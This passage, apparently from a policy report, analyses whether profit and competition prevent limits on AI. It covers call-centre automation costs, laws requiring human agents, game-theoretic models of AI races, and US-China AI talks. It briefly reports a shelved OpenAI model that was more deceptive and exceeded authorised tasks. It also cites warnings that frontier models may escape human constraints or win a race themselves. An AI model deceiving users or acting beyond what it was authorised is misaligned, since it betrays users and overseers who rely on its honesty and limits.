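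A saving of $1.90 is about 32% of the original cost. Revelio Labs reports that the chief executive of TaskUs, a large outsourcing company, has said AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25% to 50%. TP, another large operator, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through a programme that combines AI with other cost cuts.

The equation probably overstates the saving from AI, because it assumes that every contact takes an agent equally long, while AI tends to resolve the easy ones. If those would have cost only $4 each in an agent's time, the saving at a 3% mistake rate falls from $1.90 to $0.70. The remaining agents also have a harder job, because fewer of their calls are simple. Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at Cornell University, told Rogelberg that people can only process so much when AI increases their caseload.

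A company's size also matters, because it has to connect the AI to its own records and test it before saving anything. If the AI saves $1.90 per contact, a company with ten million contacts a year saves $19 million, which would pay for a lot of engineering. A company with ten thousand contacts saves only $19,000 and may reasonably keep its existing system.

### Companies that cut early

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna equated this to the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

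Within a month, Klarna could count the conversations that the AI handled. It takes much longer to find out how many customers have left because of poor service or will not recommend the company to a friend. A company in this position knows a and r fairly well but has to guess f·L, and it has an incentive to guess low if it wants to show investors a quick saving.

The software company Salesforce made a larger cut. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that it had eliminated 4,000 customer service roles and that the remaining 5,000 support workers would share their work with AI agents, according to Rogelberg. That is a reduction of 44%. "I need less heads," Benioff said. Salesforce sells AI agents to other companies, so Benioff had a reason to advertise how many people they could replace. Fewer than 4,000 people may have lost their jobs, because an employer can move support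 staff to other departments.

These cases show that large cuts are possible, but companies rarely publicise decisions to keep their agents, so surveys give a better idea of what is typical. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) describes a survey of 275 customer service leaders by the research firm Gartner. Only 21% said their organisations had reduced the number of human agents because of AI. Those organisations had cut 16.7% of their agents on average over the previous 18 months.

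In the same survey, 7% of leaders had rehired people after earlier job cuts, and another 11% planned to do so within 18 months. If all of the 7% had cut jobs because of AI, a third of the organisations that made such cuts have already reversed some of them. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, blames companies that cut staff based on what they expect AI to do rather than what it has done. Gartner predicts that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027.

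Profit-seeking companies thus act on forecasts, and their forecasts about AI are often wrong. Rehiring may be temporary. A company that replaced its agents too early in 2025 can try again with a better model, and it will have learned from the first attempt which contacts to leave to people.

### How many jobs AI has replaced

The figures seem to conflict. Revelio Labs found that the number of call-centre workers had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after more than a decade without such a fall. It also found that the most recent decline was the steepest. But Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, pointed out that call-centre employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled to two million.

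The figures conflict partly because they measure different things. Gartner asked about cuts that leaders attributed to AI, whereas Revelio Labs counted all changes in headcount, whatever the cause. If the organisations that cut were about as large as the others, a 16.7% cut at 21% of organisations amounts to 3.5% of all agents in 18 months. Revelio's 5.3% decline took almost three years. The two results are compatible, since both imply that the industry is shrinking by about 2% a year.

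The Philippine figures cover only one country and end in 2025. According to Revelio Labs, the global decline started in high-income countries, which fits the prediction that companies will replace their most expensive agents first. Jobs may also have moved from the United States to the Philippines while the worldwide total fell. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Rogelberg that AI may encourage such moves by making it easier to trade work across languages.

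Revelio Labs found that call-centre employment in middle-income countries had stalled or declined since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, while Sellers described Philippine outsourcing as still growing in August 2026. These accounts may differ because the Philippines is taking work from other countries. The Philippine figures also come from an industry association whose members provide IT and back-office services as well as answering calls, so they may include many people who are not call-centre agents.

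Slok also relies on the fall in Philippine unemployment from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026. This is weak evidence, because many countries were recovering from the pandemic in 2021 and the industry's two million workers are only about 4% of the Philippine workforce. If one in twenty of them lost their job and didn't find another, national unemployment would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points.

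It is also hard to know how much of the global decline AI caused. Call centres in rich countries were already losing work to websites, apps and cheaper countries before ChatGPT existed. According to Revelio Labs, call-centre employment in middle-income countries used to rise in step with other office and administrative jobs, but since ChatGPT's launch only the other jobs have kept growing. A general recession would have affected both, so the comparison makes AI a more likely cause than a weak economy, though it doesn't prove that AI was responsible.

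Most employers are shrinking their call centres quietly. In the survey that Gibson describes, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze and only 20% reported forced reductions. An earlier survey by Gartner (2026), of 321 leaders in September and October 2025, found that 63% were gradually reducing their frontline staff by not replacing people who left. Call-centre workers change jobs often, so staff numbers can fall quickly this way. If three in ten agents leave each year, a complete hiring freeze cuts staff by 30% in twelve months without dismissals.

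A hiring freeze hurts the people who would otherwise have got the jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found a pattern like this in American payroll records up to September 2025. In occupations highly exposed to AI, including customer service and software development, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, after allowing for changes that affected whole companies. Employment of experienced workers remained stable. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks rather than helping people with them.

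Agents who do leave rarely move up. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of those who moved to other work reached technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. These poor prospects create a political reason to restrict automation, unrelated to superintelligence, that has already led to some laws.

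### Whether cheaper service creates more work

Slok attributes the growth in the Philippines to an effect that the economist William Stanley Jevons described in 1865. More efficient steam engines made coal more useful, so people burned more of it. In the same way, Slok argues, companies that can serve a customer more cheaply will serve more customers, open more ways to contact them and enter more markets.

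Call centres can adopt AI without cutting jobs, depending on how much of the agents' work it takes over. AI in call centres began with tools that helped agents. In 2023 Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond published a study of more than 5,000 customer support agents, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. The assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 14% on average, and it helped new agents much more than experienced ones. If agents handle 14% more contacts per hour, a company needs 14% more contacts to keep them all employed, and a growing business could easily find them.

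An AI that resolves 60% of contacts alone, by contrast, leaves only 40% for agents, so the number of contacts would have to rise to two and a half times its former level to keep the same number of agents at work. In the first row of the table, the cost per contact falls by about a third, from $6 to $4.10. Few companies would handle two and a half times as many contacts as a result, because customers mostly call when something has gone wrong, and a lower cost per contact won't give them more problems.

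Companies could still use cheap service for things they never did before, such as staying open all night or calling every customer after a delivery. But AI would do much of this new work too. Slok's argument is therefore more convincing for the assistants of 2023 than for the agents that companies were installing in 2026, and it can explain more than a delay in job losses only if demand increases greatly.

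The effect on demand also matters for a ban on AI. If lower prices lead companies to use much more AI, their total spending on it can grow. AI developers then have more revenue to spend on research, so a customer service manager who only wants to shorten a queue also helps pay for more capable models.

### Savings that add little

A company can save money by automating even if the new method is hardly better than the old one. In 2019 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo described "so-so" technologies, which are just productive enough for companies to adopt them but raise productivity very little. When a technology raises productivity a lot, lower prices and higher incomes create demand for workers elsewhere. A so-so technology displaces workers without creating much of this demand.

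In the call-centre equation, an AI that costs $0.50 per contact, resolves 60% of contacts and mishandles 7.5% saves the company $0.10 on a contact that used to cost $6. The saving is less than 2%, but the company needs 60% less of its agents' time. A company that cares only about the saving will still replace agents with the AI.

The saving also leaves out the time that customers lose. Suppose that the 40% of customers whom the AI can't help each waste five minutes before they reach a person, and that they value their time at $20 an hour. They lose about $1.67 each, or $0.67 averaged over all contacts. The company gains only $0.10 per contact, so customers lose more than it gains. In the first row of the table, where the AI makes fewer mistakes, the company gains $1.90 per contact, which is more than the value of the customers' lost time.

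Anyone who argues that someone will always build whatever is valuable enough therefore needs to specify who gets the value. Companies respond to what they can earn, which may be much more or much less than a technology is worth to society. A government that made companies pay for wasted time would discourage the first kind of replacement but not the second. Companies would drop the wasteful system for their own benefit, so the government would not have to work against the profit motive.

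### Laws that guarantee a human

Spain has gone further than most countries in regulating this. *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025) bars companies from using answering machines or similar systems as the only way for customers to reach them. Customers who call or write electronically can ask for a person at any point in the conversation, and companies must answer 95% of these requests within three minutes on average. Customers dissatisfied with the agent can then ask for a supervisor.

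The law covers suppliers of basic services such as water, energy and transport, whatever their size. It also covers other businesses that sell to consumers if they have at least 250 employees, annual turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. A company can't avoid the law by using a call centre abroad. Rules specific to banking and telecommunications take priority in those industries. In a dispute, the company has to prove that it complied.

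Spain's law came into force on 28 December 2025, but companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt their services, according to KPMG (2026) and Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*. The law's preamble mentions a six-month transition. In early December 2026, it is therefore too soon to know how the law will affect employment.

The law doesn't prohibit companies from replacing agents, and its preamble allows them to use AI. Its effect on jobs will depend on how many customers ask for a person. In the first row of the table, the AI mishandles 3% of all contacts, or one for every twenty it resolves. If that ratio stays the same when some customers opt out, each contact the AI resolves saves $6 of an agent's time and costs $2 in mistakes, a gain of $4. The company still pays $0.50 for every contact, so it profits from the AI as long as the AI resolves more than one contact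 in eight. It would lose money only if more than about four in five of the customers the AI could have helped insisted on a person.

That many customers are unlikely to insist on a person. In a Gartner survey of 5,801 American customers in early 2025, 54% trusted human agents more than AI for product or service recommendations, while 32% trusted AI more. If 54% of the customers whom the AI could have helped asked for a person, the saving would fall from $1.90 to about $0.60 per contact. Companies would also need enough staff to answer within three minutes at busy times. The Spanish law could therefore preserve many jobs without making AI unprofitable.

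American legislators have concentrated on jobs that move abroad. The U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from the Democrat Ruben Gallego and the Republican Jim Justice, would require a company to tell a customer at the start of a conversation that they are dealing with AI, and to transfer them immediately to a human agent in the United States on request. Every year the company would certify to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, whether it had complied.

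Employers that moved call-centre work overseas would face heavier penalties. They would lose access to new federal grants and guaranteed loans for five years, unless they qualified for an exemption. Those that already had a grant or loan would pay a monthly penalty of 8.3% of its value, which adds up to almost the whole amount in a year. These penalties could strongly deter a company that depends on federal money, but would have little effect on one that receives none.

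The bill has no similar penalty for replacing agents with software. It defines relocation as moving call-centre operations to another country, so a company that closed an office in Ohio and installed AI would not count as relocating. The bill might even encourage companies to replace agents with AI. A company that can't use a $2 agent abroad has to compare the AI with a $6 agent at home, and on the figures in the table this turns a loss of $0.50 into a saving of $1.90. The right to reach an American agent would limit the effect, but only for customers who use it.

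The bill has not become law and, like the Sanders-Casar bill, will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Its sponsors introduced it on 29 July 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The Communications Workers of America, a trade union, was still campaigning for it shortly before the November 2026 elections, according to America's Work Force Union Podcast's *CWA on Call Centers and Ohio AFL-CIO on Election Prep*. According to the programme's description, Texas, Louisiana and New York have passed similar laws against moving call-centre jobs abroad.

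The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet companies, has considered similar measures. *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (FCC, 2026), a proposal adopted in March, asked for comments on limiting the share of calls that companies can send abroad and on giving customers a right to an agent in the United States. Seven months later AT&T, one of the largest companies the FCC regulates, announced that it would move customer service for home internet, home phone and most mobile contracts to employees in the United States by the end of 2027. *AT&T to Bring Back Customer Service Jobs to U.S. by 2027* (Keith, 2026) reports that many of the new positions will be full-time union jobs.

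AT&T presented this as part of a wider effort to hire Americans without university degrees. The timing suggests the threat of regulation may also have influenced the company, but AT&T could have had other reasons, such as complaints about its service. The announcement is evidence that a large company will sometimes choose more expensive labour. It doesn't show that AT&T has rejected AI, because the company could employ its human agents in the US and still use AI to answer many calls.

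### Profit and a ban on more capable AI

None of these measures forbids a company to replace its agents. Legislators have not tried a prohibition in call centres, so we can't learn from them whether one would fail against the profit motive. Call centres do show that rules can weaken that motive. A right to a human reduces the share of contacts that AI resolves, compensation for mistakes raises the cost per contact, and a tax would raise the price of the AI. In the first row of the table, a tax of $2 per contact would turn the company's profit into a loss. If a company ignored the rules, it would also have to consider the penalty and its chance of getting caught, which depend on enforcement.

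Profit explains well why companies adopt AI that already works and is legal. The managers who buy it can test it on their own customers, and competition gives them another reason to hurry. Building a much more capable model is a different kind of investment, because the developer has to spend the money before anyone knows what the model can do or how many people will pay for it. Its investors expect to get their money back from future sales.

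A credible ban would reduce those expected sales even before data centre inspections began. An investor would not spend $10 billion on a model that no customer could lawfully use, unless there was a good chance that the ban would be repealed or that the model could be sold elsewhere. A ban on deployment is therefore more effective than it first appears. It would do less to deter a government that wanted a superintelligence for its own purposes, because it would not need paying customers.

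Call centres also have no obvious need for superintelligence. Most of the proposed bans would leave existing models in use, so a company in the first row of the table would keep its saving of $1.90 per contact. It would lose the chance to use a better model that resolved 80% of contacts with fewer mistakes, which would raise the saving to $3.50. On ten million contacts a year, the extra $1.60 is worth $16 million.

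That is enough money to make a large company oppose a ban, and thousands of companies in other industries have similar sums at stake. But some of the improvement would come even under a ban, as companies learned to use the permitted models better and connected them to more of their own systems. Supporters of a ban can reduce these companies' opposition by letting this continue and by setting the limit high enough to allow the AI that most businesses want. AI developers would be harder to satisfy, because they have raised money by promising far more capable models, and a ban would take away much of what their investors paid for.

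## Whether competition forces companies and countries to continue

A developer willing to give up a profitable model may still build it because it expects a rival to build one. The argument from competition is therefore harder to answer than those from boredom or profit, since a race can continue even if everyone in it wants it to end. But rivals do sometimes hold back, and game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect one another, helps explain when they can.

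### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Promises don't help, because each side would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own.

In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but one of them may run after a passing hare. Because a share of the stag is worth more than a hare, a hunter who trusts the others has no reason to leave, but one who expects them to leave should take the hare.

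People who say competition makes a ban impossible usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race to build superintelligence. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets −2. If both race, neither gains an advantage and each gets 0. But if either country races, there is a chance p of a disaster, which leaves both with −20 instead.

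A country that races alone therefore gets 5 with probability 1 − p and −20 with probability p, which averages 5 − 25p. The other averages follow in the same way:

| What happens | Average payoff to a country | If p is 2% | If p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 5 − 25p | 4.5 | 0 |
| It holds back and the other races | −2 − 18p | −2.36 | −5.6 |
| Both race | −20p | −0.4 | −4 |

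If the chance of disaster is 2%, each country does better by racing, whether the other holds back (a payoff of 4.5 instead of 3) or races (−0.4 instead of −2.36). The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get −0.4 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

If the chance of disaster is 20%, a country that races alone gets 0, which is worse than the 3 it gets if both hold back. But a country that expects the other to race still does slightly better by racing too (−4 instead of −5.6). Each country therefore does best by matching the other, which makes this an assurance game. It becomes one when the chance of disaster, p, rises above 8%, the point where the payoff from racing alone (5 − 25p) equals 3.

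In the assurance game, the countries also need some trust. Holding back is the better choice if a country's confidence that the other will hold back exceeds (2 − 2p) ÷ 23p, where p is the chance of disaster. The required confidence is 78% when the chance of disaster is 10%, 35% when it is 20%, and about 9% when it is 50%. Fear can therefore partly replace trust, so two governments that deeply distrust each other could still both hold back if they feared the same disaster enough.

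In this example, the payoffs and the advantages of victory stayed the same, and only beliefs about the danger changed. But each country acts on its own belief. If one government puts the danger at 2% and the other at 20%, the first will race, and the second, knowing this, will race too. An outside observer might conclude that neither government was worried, even though the second would gladly have kept an agreement.

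Rivals also usually face this choice repeatedly. AI companies release models every few months and can see much of what their competitors do, so one company can hold back a little, then hold back more if others do the same. Repetition can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a side that cheats can expect the other to stop cooperating. This works only while neither side can win so decisively that later retaliation no longer matters, and many people expect superintelligence to give one side such a victory.

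### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

Katja Grace, who founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, thinks the comparison with an arms race misleads people about their own interests. In an arms race, a country that gets ahead can win. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, Grace (2023) argues that the winner of a race to advanced AI might be the AI itself, in which case even the fastest competitor loses by hurrying. She compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far bank. Everyone could get across by walking carefully, but one person starts to run, reasoning that somebody else might run less carefully.

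Grace lists several factors that determine whether racing makes sense, including how much safety a slower pace adds and how much the danger rises when another party speeds up. The second matters a lot in the worked example, which assumed that a disaster was equally likely whether one country raced or two. Suppose instead that each racing country has an independent 20% chance of causing a disaster. If both race, the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 36%, and the average payoff falls from −4 to −7.2. A country that stays out while the other races still averages −5.6, so staying out is now the better choice.

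On this assumption, if the chance of disaster is above 10%, each country does best by holding back whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other. The situation is an assurance game only between 8% and 10%, and below 8% it remains a prisoner's dilemma.

A government that wants to race can argue that its own project would be safer than its rival's, so winning would reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose a careful developer's AI would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a careless one's 30%. If the careful developer stays out, the risk is 30%. If it races and has an even chance of finishing first, the average risk falls to 20%, which seems to justify racing. But competing may lead the careful developer to cut corners and the careless one to cut more. If their risks rise to 20% and 40%, the average is 30%, the same as if the careful developer had stayed out.

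Grace's argument establishes that rivalry alone settles very little about whether to race. Two people can agree about how hostile China and the United States are and still disagree about whether either should race, because they disagree about how likely disaster is. Her argument does not show that holding back is always wise. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1% is in a prisoner's dilemma whichever assumption is right, and calling it thin ice will not change that person's mind.

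### How rivalry affects caution

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled the pressure to neglect safety in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety level.

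A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If all n teams choose the same safety s, a team that secretly cuts its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the cut gains it d × s × e/μ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the cut makes its own AI more dangerous, which costs it d/n on average. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

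Safety = μ/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, a μ of 1 and full enmity, safety is 0.5 and the world has a 50% chance of disaster. Doubling the number of teams cuts safety to 0.25. Halving the enmity between the original two teams raises safety to 1, which eliminates the danger. A larger μ also increases safety, because a team's chance of winning then depends more on its skill and less on the risks it takes.

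The most surprising result of Armstrong and colleagues is that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. The chances of disaster below are for a μ of 2 and full enmity:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When two teams know nothing about their positions in the race, both stay fully safe, because a small cut in safety is unlikely to decide the race and would make their own success riskier. If they know they are almost level, a small cut would put either of them in front, so they undercut each other until the leader keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. A leader that is far ahead can still be careful, but the close races raise the average danger.

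Adding a team usually increases the danger too, except when there is very little enmity between teams and each knows only its own capability. In that case, more capable teams choose more safety, and the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two.

Full enmity is an extreme assumption, since few people would consider a foreign company's success as bad as everyone dying. In the example above, a country gets 5 for winning, −2 for being left behind and −20 in a disaster. Being left behind is 7 points worse than winning and a disaster is 25 points worse, so the country's enmity is 7/25, or 0.28. With a μ of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, two such rivals would be fully safe, but five would have a 29% chance of disaster. The number of companies in the race may therefore matter even when their enmity is low.

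The model leaves out laws and agreements, each team chooses its level of safety only once, and only the winner's AI can do any damage. The model is therefore better evidence of the direction of competitive pressure than of its size. It also suggests that when rivals share information, they may take more risks if they learn that they are nearly level, but fewer if they learn that the technology is more dangerous than they thought. A useful exchange would therefore focus on accidents and safety methods rather than on who is ahead.

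### What the companies have done

Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed Amodei's September call for a slower pace. Their support doesn't show which game the companies are playing, because in both games, rivals would like everyone to slow down. An endorsement also requires no sacrifice until somebody has to act on it. The evidence has to come from what the companies have given up while their rivals carried on.

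OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

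OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is evidence against the claim that competition always forces companies to continue. The model was finished, rivals were selling theirs, and no law required OpenAI to wait. But the sacrifice was fairly small, because OpenAI went without a new flagship model for about a month and kept developing the next one during that time. It also had commercial reasons to wait, since customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The decision shows that a company will hold back a product that fails its tests, but not that it would hold back one that passed them and was dangerous only because it was so capable.

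OpenAI later said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. These delays will be much better evidence of restraint if they continue and rivals use them to take customers.

Anthropic's 14-day wait and postponed training run have also slowed it slightly while its rivals carried on. Two leading companies have thus held back first, without waiting for a law or a treaty, which a strict prisoner's dilemma would not predict. However, neither has stopped building more capable models or risked losing its place among the leaders. Companies can apparently withstand delays of a few weeks, but no frontier company has tested whether it could withstand a delay of a year.

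Companies can be sincere in this, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma can want a rule that it would be foolish to follow alone. In the worked example with a 2% chance of disaster, a 2-point fine for racing would make holding back the better choice whatever the other side did. Both sides would then hold back and get 3 instead of −0.4, and neither would pay the fine. A government could impose such a rule on all the companies in its country. The United States and China have no authority above them, so they must either agree on penalties themselves or rely on shared fear.

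### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China's commerce ministry announced that the first talks took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

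Later that month Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, and the two countries announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. It was not clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to disclose.

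*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that even the two governments' announcements differed. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Trump does, but the Chinese version kept the term "AI". The American version promised another exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese one "in November 2026".

Chinese negotiators had wanted to use that meeting to fill in the details. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed what the two sides might discuss: how to define a major risk and a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what would happen to a side that failed to do so. The last point is the most important for cooperation, because a promise to report incidents means little if a government can quietly ignore it.

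It is unclear whether officials held that round. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due, and public statements had not yet explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A week later, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for November. The article, by Gilad Abiri, proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

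Trump and Xi discussed AI on November 19th at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person's involvement (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

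Trump also said that he and Xi favoured minimum guardrails for AI, but that they had not discussed what the minimum was (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)).

Both leaders publicly accepted the limit in the military understanding despite their rivalry. But it restricts only how armies use AI and leaves each country free to make AI as capable as it can. Even in the middle of a race, a general who wants to keep control of weapons has a selfish reason to agree to it. The dialogue doesn't limit capabilities either. Its agenda covers model testing and communication about incidents, "without a commitment to slow AI development" (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

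The agreements are weak evidence that either country will hold back, because a government that intends to race could have agreed to all of them. Chow reports that former American officials defended the talks partly because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Washington would want that insight just as much if it intended to race.

The incident channel could still be useful. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model and Beijing reported it honestly, officials in Washington might raise their estimate of the danger. In the worked example, a government that raised its estimate from 2% to 20% would switch from always wanting to race to wanting to hold back with any rival it half trusted. The channel would also give each side practice in admitting something embarrassing and seeing how the other reacted. But it would fail if both governments treated accidents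 as state secrets, as seems likely if they are as suspicious of each other as they seem. Analysts who spoke to CBS News in September for *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* blamed mutual distrust for much of the danger.

### Trump's opposition to limits

On the morning of Xi's visit in September, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). After the summit, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen, on the day he spoke of minimum guardrails, Trump again opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges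 U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

At the September meeting he explained that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Bessent argued in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers were already using. Both statements fit a government that believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma where disaster is unlikely and the main danger is being left behind.

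The US government has also tried to slow China's AI development instead of its own. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Amodei wants controls like these to protect the American lead so that a slowdown is possible. But to China they look like a sign that the United States intends to win, which makes American assurances harder to believe.

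Trump's position is strong evidence that the United States will not agree to a ban while he holds these views, but much weaker evidence that competition forces any American president to take the same position. Amodei and Sanders face the same rival and want limits, which suggests that the disagreement comes more from beliefs about the danger than from the rivalry.

### What Chinese officials have said

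Xi was more open to limits, at least in public. At the White House, he said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). In Shenzhen, he again urged them to coordinate on safety. China's foreign ministry has said it wants to continue the dialogue with Washington, but that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

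A leader can say all of this and still race to develop AI. Every laboratory claims that its AI is under human control, and a long negotiation among nearly 200 countries would not restrict anyone soon. China would also gain diplomatically by sounding more responsible than the United States, particularly among countries that fear American dominance.

*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (Qiushi, 2026), an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative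 outlet.

Party officials learn from *Qiushi* which views are safe to hold, so the essay suggests that at least some senior people in Beijing take the danger seriously, or want their subordinates to. This matters because determinists often assume that China would never stop. But we cannot tell from the essay how likely anyone in the leadership thinks a disaster is, and a leader who put the probability at 3% could approve every sentence and keep racing. Beijing could provide better evidence by delaying a Chinese model that was ready for release, or by accepting a limit on its own laboratories that it also asked of American ones.

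### What the compute gap means for restraint

China may also have an interest in limits because it is behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but it is held back by its chips. Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

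The estimate compares two sites, not two countries, so China's total compute could be a larger or smaller share of the American total. Chinese developers also get a lot out of the compute they have. The six-month lag that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 is much smaller than a fourteenfold difference in computing capacity would suggest.

The gap is evidence of what China can do, but offers little direct evidence of what it is willing to do. A country that is behind may welcome a common limit because it would stop the leader from pulling further ahead. That would explain Xi's calls for safeguards even if he had no fear of AI. He would have less reason to accept a freeze on everyone's computing capacity, because it would lock in the American advantage.

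A large lead in compute weakens the claim that the United States has to keep going at full speed. A country that is far ahead can be careful and still keep its lead, as the leading team can in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. American officials who say that China is many years behind in chips, as Bessent did in November, cannot easily also argue that a delay of a few months would let China win. They could reply that nobody can be sure how long the lead will last, but that uncertainty is a reason to keep a slowdown short and does not make one impossible.

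## Civil technologies that societies have held back

A society that held back a useful technology for a long time would show that profit and competition do not always determine which technologies people use. AI Impacts, the forecasting project that Grace founded, has searched history for such cases. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if somebody might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up over harms that would not directly affect them. It would count a power company that gave up cheap electricity to protect strangers from radiation, but not a carmaker that dropped an unpopular model.

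### How AI Impacts chose and valued its cases

The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work, then chose promising ones to investigate. By October 2023 they had investigated three: nuclear power, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven other plausible cases that they had not investigated, including airships, fracking and the genetic engineering of humans.

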